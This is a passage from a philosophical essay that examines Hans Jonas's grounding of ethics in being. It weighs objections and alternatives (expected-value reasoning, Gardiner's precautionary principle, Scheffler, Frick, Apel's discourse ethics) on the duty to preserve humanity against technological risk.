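Another option is to treat the axiom openly as a first principle. Ricoeur summed up the foundation of Jonas's ethics in three axioms, that life says yes to life, that the idea of humanity demands to become real, and that being is worth more than not being. Every ethical theory has to start somewhere, and a utilitarian cannot prove that suffering is bad either. This reading fits the endnote and makes the argument's form defensible, since a conclusion about duty can follow from a premise about value. But Jonas would then have to give up the claim to have grounded ethics in being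 alone. He would also have to defend his axiom against others. The claim that suffering is bad seems at least as certain as the claim that any purpose is better than none, and the two conflict over whether a world of unrelieved torment would be better than a world without purpose.

### The tuberculosis bacterium

Suppose that doctors could eradicate the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, a disease that kills more than a million people a year. By step 2, the bacterium's capacity to have purposes is good in itself, because Jonas finds purposes wherever there is metabolism. By step 3, it ought to exist. Step 4 applies once eradication is possible, because the bacterium is then vulnerable and its survival is under human control. So far, the argument gives the doctors a duty to protect the bacterium.

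Step 5 does not cancel that duty, because it puts the survival of humanity first, and tuberculosis does not threaten that. People have lived with the disease for thousands of years. To justify eradication, Jonas has to hold that the lives of individual patients count for more than the existence of a species of bacterium.

Jonas cannot justify saving a patient over the bacteria infecting them by appealing to the common view that patients suffer and bacteria don't, because he held that purposiveness is good with or without feeling. He cannot decide by counting purposive beings either, since one patient may carry many millions of bacteria. The Center for Humans and Nature points out that he accepted that life must use life to exist. This allows a patient to kill the bacteria in their lungs, but it equally allows the bacteria to feed on the patient, so it gives a doctor no reason to help the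 patient rather than the bacteria.

Theis quotes a passage in which Jonas does take a side, writing that nature must give way to human beings and their "higher dignity". Nearly everyone wants this answer, but nothing in steps 2 to 4 supports it, and the priority in step 5 concerns humanity's continued existence, not each human life.

In his earlier work, Jonas arranged living things by their degree of freedom. To use that order to rank their value, he would have to add the premise that a freer life is a greater good. The axiom doesn't supply that premise, because it compares having purposes with having none, not one purposive life with another. A grown dog can also perceive and do far more than a newborn baby, so if Jonas is to keep the newborn as his model case, the ranking must count what a creature can become as well as what it can do now.

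## Whether an ethics of technological risk needs this foundation

Jonas wrote about bacteria and newborns to guide decisions about technology, but a government could follow his guidance without having a view on either. He put his rules for risk in the book's second chapter, before he argued that nature has purposes or that purposes are good. The rules might therefore stand even if his derivation of ethics from being fails, provided they are sound and something else supports them.

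### Fear, forecasts and stakes

Jonas thought people recognise evils more readily than goods. Dinneen quotes his remark that "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Someone who cannot define human dignity may still recoil at the idea of a population kept content with drugs, and may learn what they value by asking why. Jonas called this method the "heuristics of fear" (a heuristic is an aid to discovery) and concluded that moral philosophy should consult our fears before our wishes.

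The fear Jonas meant takes effort, unlike the fear of violent death on which the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built his politics. Because ordinary fear fades with distance, Jonas held that people have two duties: to imagine the distant effects of technology, using the best science they have, and to let those effects move them. He treated these forecasts as thought experiments that did not need to be certain, since an imagined disaster can reveal a moral principle even if it never happens.

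This is reasonable as a method of discovery, but people also recoil from things that turn out to be harmless. In vitro fertilisation horrified many people in the 1970s and horrifies far fewer now. Fear can draw attention to something that may be worth protecting, but people still have to judge whether it is.

When forecasts conflict, Jonas would "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because the stakes are high and predictions about technology are poor. But there is often a prophecy of doom about doing without a technology as well. A government that bans a new pesticide because it might poison rivers may be risking a famine. To apply the rule, the government needs to know which disaster matters more.

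Jonas gave part of the answer in his axiom that no action may stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". He thought this axiom justified giving priority to bad forecasts, and it means that no benefit can justify risking that kind of disaster. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, presents the axiom as a check on unlimited trust in technological progress.

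### How the rule follows from the foundation

Vogel quotes the passage that connects the rule to Jonas's account of nature. Purposiveness reaches its "highest and most dangerous peak" in human beings, who can choose their own ends and have the power to pursue them. They can use that power to ruin what nature has achieved in them, so their first duty is not to ruin it. Jonas directs this duty to the "idea of man" and not to future individuals, so its strength doesn't depend on how many people will live, and benefits to individuals cannot cancel it.

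Jonas also held that the presence of life is "absolutely and infinitely" better than its absence. If so, no finite benefit could make up for losing it. But other living things could survive humanity's extinction, so to justify the no-stake rule he needs human life to be infinitely better than other life. In the passage Vogel quotes on this point, Jonas says only that responsible life brings "a qualitative intensification" of the value of being, and an intensification could be very large but still finite.

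Even if Jonas could establish that humanity's existence has infinite value, this would make it hard for governments to compare policies. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, amounts to an infinite expected loss. Almost everything a government does has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so all its options would come out equally bad.

### A worked example

Suppose that a new technology would save 20 million lives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. One common way to decide whether to use it is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the expected loss with the benefit. The expected loss here is one thousandth of 8 billion, or 8 million lives, which is less than the 20 million saved, so the technology is acceptable by this method.

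Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. If there would have been 100 billion of them, the total loss is 108 billion lives and the expected loss is 108 million, so the technology fails. If engineers then reduce the chance of disaster to 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss falls to about 11 lives and the technology passes easily.

| Chance of extinction | People counted | Expected loss | Expected-value test | No-stake rule |
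|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million | passes | forbids |
| 1 in 1,000 | 108 billion | 108 million | fails | forbids |
| 1 in 10 billion | 108 billion | about 11 | passes | forbids |

Under the no-stake rule, people don't have to guess how many descendants they will have. At a risk of 1 in 10 billion, the technology fails the expected-value test only if the future population exceeds about 200 million billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that at least 10 million billion people could live if the Earth supported a billion at a time for another billion years. The expected loss would then be a million lives and the technology would still pass, but it may well fail if people settle other planets. It seems wrong for the fate of 20 million people now alive to depend on the prospects for space travel.

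On the other hand, the no-stake rule would let those 20 million die to avoid a minute risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid or comet destroying humanity's future within a century at about one in a million. If he is right, humanity faces a 1 in 10 billion risk from that source roughly every four days. Jonas might reply that he meant only serious risks, but then someone has to decide how large a risk must be to count as serious, and the size of the benefit seems relevant to that decision.

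The rule also protects humanity's "essence", which a count of lives leaves out. A drug might prevent 20 million deaths from violence but leave everyone unable to take responsibility for anything. It kills nobody, so it passes the expected-value test as set up here, but Jonas would forbid it, and many people would agree with him. The rule is harder to apply to a drug that only makes people more docile, because Jonas gives no measure of how much people can change before they lose their essence.

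The rule doesn't settle what to do when inaction is dangerous too. Suppose the technology is the only defence against a plague that has a 1 in 500 chance of killing everyone. Using the technology stakes humanity's existence, and so does leaving it unused. Jonas speaks of the hazards of *action*, so he could say that a government that does nothing isn't gambling. But that fits badly with his model of responsibility, because parents who fail to feed a baby are as much to blame as those who harm it.

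Jonas did say, when discussing wagers, that a leader may risk a whole nation to save it from ruin, but never for progress. If this were extended to humanity, it would permit a dangerous defence against the plague without settling how dangerous the defence may be. A natural fix is to minimise the risk of extinction first and consider everything else afterwards. The government would then use the technology, since a 1 in 1,000 risk is smaller than a 1 in 500 risk. But it would also have to sacrifice any number of lives to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion.

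### Grounds that need no philosophy of nature

Expected-value reasoning doesn't require Jonas's claim that even bacteria have purposes. It does require the premise that adding good lives makes the world better. Many people doubt this, because a couple who decide not to have a child seem to deprive nobody of anything. Anyone who uses this reasoning must also choose between total and average welfare. If only the average matters, it might be no loss if humanity ended after a very happy last generation. And if future lives were likely to be miserable, the calculation would favour extinction, whereas Jonas wanted humanity to continue even then.

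Precaution offers a way to decide without reliable probabilities. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defended a rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He confined it to cases where:

- people have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
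- the other options have outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner also required the dangers to be realistic, which stops people from blocking a technology by inventing a disaster. His principle does not apply to the example above, because the probabilities are given and the potential gain of 20 million lives is large. It would apply to an untested scheme to alter the climate for slightly better harvests, if nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was. The principle is more limited than Jonas's rule and more plausible, but it assumes that extinction is unacceptable without explaining why.

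Samuel Scheffler looks for that reason in what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most would be dismayed and many of their projects would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to continue the work. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so that humanity ends without anyone dying early. If present activities would lose their point in such a world, people now alive have a strong reason to want successors, and that reason doesn't depend on any claims the successors have.

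Scheffler's argument relies on a prediction about how people would react, and some might carry on gardening or playing chess much as before. Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) relies less on reactions. Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to anything with such value includes sustaining it. This doesn't give us reason to create as many people as possible, just as valuing a language gives someone reason to keep it alive but not to maximise its speakers.

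Frick's position is very close to Jonas's duty to the "idea of man". It supports the conclusion of step 5 directly, without claiming that nature has purposes or that every purpose is good, so it avoids the difficulty about the tuberculosis bacterium. Frick still needs the premise that humanity has this value, but Jonas also needs a premise about value, the ontological axiom, and more people are likely to accept Frick's.

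### Apel and the duty to keep arguing

Karl-Otto Apel hoped to do without any such premise. In Apel (1987), *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future*, he tried to come to terms with Jonas's book, whose sense of the danger he shared. *Ética da responsabilidade e ética do discurso* (dos Santos, 2010) explains that Apel thought science had made a universal ethics more urgent than ever but had also made it look impossible, because people had come to regard only testable or deducible claims as rational.

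Bruneault (2012), in *Comment définir une éthique pour notre civilisation technologique*, points out that Apel accepted the separation of "is" from "ought", and looked for moral norms in the practice of argument. The resulting view is known as discourse ethics. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- Anyone who seriously claims that something is true invites others to test the claim.
- The invitation treats those others as having an equal right to object.
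- It extends beyond the people present to an unlimited community of possible participants.
- Anyone who argues against these norms relies on them in doing so.

Apel concluded that people must bring their actual discussions closer to this ideal, and that they must keep the human species alive, since otherwise there would be no discussions to improve. He believed this rationally justified Jonas's claim that there must be people in the future. He objected that Jonas's own justification rested on a personal metaphysical decision that could not be defended against a sceptic. Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, adds that Jonas's argument is circular, because Jonas can derive a duty to take responsibility from human nature only if he has already included responsibility in his description of human nature.

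Bruneault replies on Jonas's behalf that Apel's norms cover how people should treat one another if there are people, but not why there should be any. He adds that if exhausting the planet's resources were the best way to approach the ideal discussion, Apel's principle would not clearly forbid it, even if this harmed later generations.

The reply is good. Members of a chess club can hold a fair debate about whether to dissolve the club. A member who argues for dissolution relies on the rules of debate, but does not assume that the club should go on meeting forever. Similarly, someone who argues that it is permissible for humanity to end has to respect their listeners, but can deny that there must always be listeners without contradicting themselves.

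Jonas similarly said, in an interview cited in *未来世代への責任と傷つきやすさ* (戸谷 [Toya], 2015), that an ethics based on relations between reasoning subjects covers only those who already exist. Apel answered a related worry about small children by saying that they are potential partners because they will be able to argue one day. This answer works better for children than for people of the distant future, because a child already exists and can grow up. If nobody has any more children, there is no potential partner to leave out.

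The German philosopher Dietrich Böhler tried to combine the two views. He reinterpreted Jonas's purposiveness as the ability to take part in discussion, and stressed that the participants have vulnerable bodies and need a habitable environment. Toya objects that this removes the intuition of goodness that moves people to act, and leaves out animals and human beings who will never be able to argue. Toya's main objection is that, for Jonas, responsibility extends to people who share no community with those who bear it. This fits Jonas's treatment of the newborn better than it fits the duty to continue humanity, because he directed that duty to an idea, not to other people.

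### Whether duty needs a cosmic ground

Lopes (2009), in *A necessidade de um fundamento metafísico para a ética em Hans Jonas*, explains that Jonas thought metaphysics unavoidable because technology endangers nature and humanity as a whole, so people have to ask whether the whole is worth preserving. Vogel imagines a follower of Heidegger replying that people already live among things that matter to them, on the earth and with other mortals, regardless of how the universe began. On this view, insisting on an absolute good behind these things is itself a kind of nihilism, because it implies that they are not good enough without it.

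Vogel thinks Jonas has replies to the charge that he looks down on finite life. The good Jonas describes begins with living things and can perish with them, so it does not lie beyond the world. People also come to know it from their own lives, not by looking at the universe from outside. These replies meet the charge, but they don't give an unconvinced reader a reason to accept his metaphysics. Vogel warns that Jonas has made so much depend on that metaphysics that nihilism seems vindicated if the argument fails to persuade.

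Vogel also quotes the French philosopher Rémi Brague, who writes that for modern people "there is no longer any connection between cosmology and ethics". Physics describes the universe, and they no longer look to it for guidance on how to live. Brague is describing what people can still believe, so he does not refute Jonas, who knew his view was out of fashion. But if Brague is right, an ethics meant to guide public policy should not depend on restoring the connection. Vogel discusses the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor too, who thinks people can stop believing in the old cosmic order and still experience nature as making claims on them. On this view, there are more options than Jonas allowed, because someone can reject his metaphysics without concluding that all value is a human invention.

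Jonas's best argument for needing a foundation concerns people who do not care whether humanity survives. Vogel quotes Jonas's worry that a nihilist may grant that every creature values its own life and still doubt "whether the whole toilsome and terrible drama is worth the trouble". Pointing out that most people want humanity to survive does not answer the nihilist, because he doesn't share that preference. Jonas concluded that only a good-in-itself could bind such a person.

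But if the nihilist plans to release a plague, his plan is already wrong by ordinary moral standards because it would kill people who want to live, and his indifference to humanity's future does not excuse him. Jonas's argument matters more where extinction would wrong nobody in this way, for instance if everyone freely decided not to have children, or where the risk to the living seems worth taking, as in the first row of the table.

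Even in these cases the foundation gives Jonas little advantage. If "binding" the nihilist means convincing him, the ontological axiom fails, because Jonas admits that a person can reject it without contradiction. If it means that the nihilist has the duty whether or not he is convinced, Frick can say the same about the value of humanity. Jonas can fairly object to anyone who rests the duty on preferences alone, and that objection applies more to Scheffler than to Frick. But a value can be independent of people's preferences without being grounded in the nature of all living things.

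A foundation might still change what people do. Goldin (2004), in *Environmental Education and Metaethics*, mostly agrees with the philosopher Dale Jamieson that theories about the source of value seldom affect conduct. Students who already object to cruelty can see what is wrong with factory farming without knowing what makes cruelty bad. Goldin makes an exception for unfamiliar decisions, where habit gives no guidance, and for cases where a theory persuades people that some good does not depend on their own good. Decisions about new technology and distant generations fit both descriptions. But a theory has this effect only on those who believe it, and Jonas doubted that argument would be enough. He considers whether a well-meaning tyranny, or even a "noble lie", might be needed to restrain consumption, in passages that Dinneen reads as warnings meant to frighten people into changing while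 they still have a choice.

### Present-day uses of Jonas

Writers who take up Jonas today tend to use his imperative without his ontology. Dinneen notes that scholars widely credit him with the theoretical groundwork for the precautionary principle, a term he never used, and Theis observes that readers have attended mainly to responsibility for future generations. Schmidt and Farrell are exceptions, since they defend the link between the ethics and the philosophy of nature. In research on artificial intelligence, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke drew on one part of the ontology, Jonas's account of metabolism, to argue in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that the artificial systems of the time had no goals of their own. Their argument did not use his claim that we have a duty to preserve humanity.
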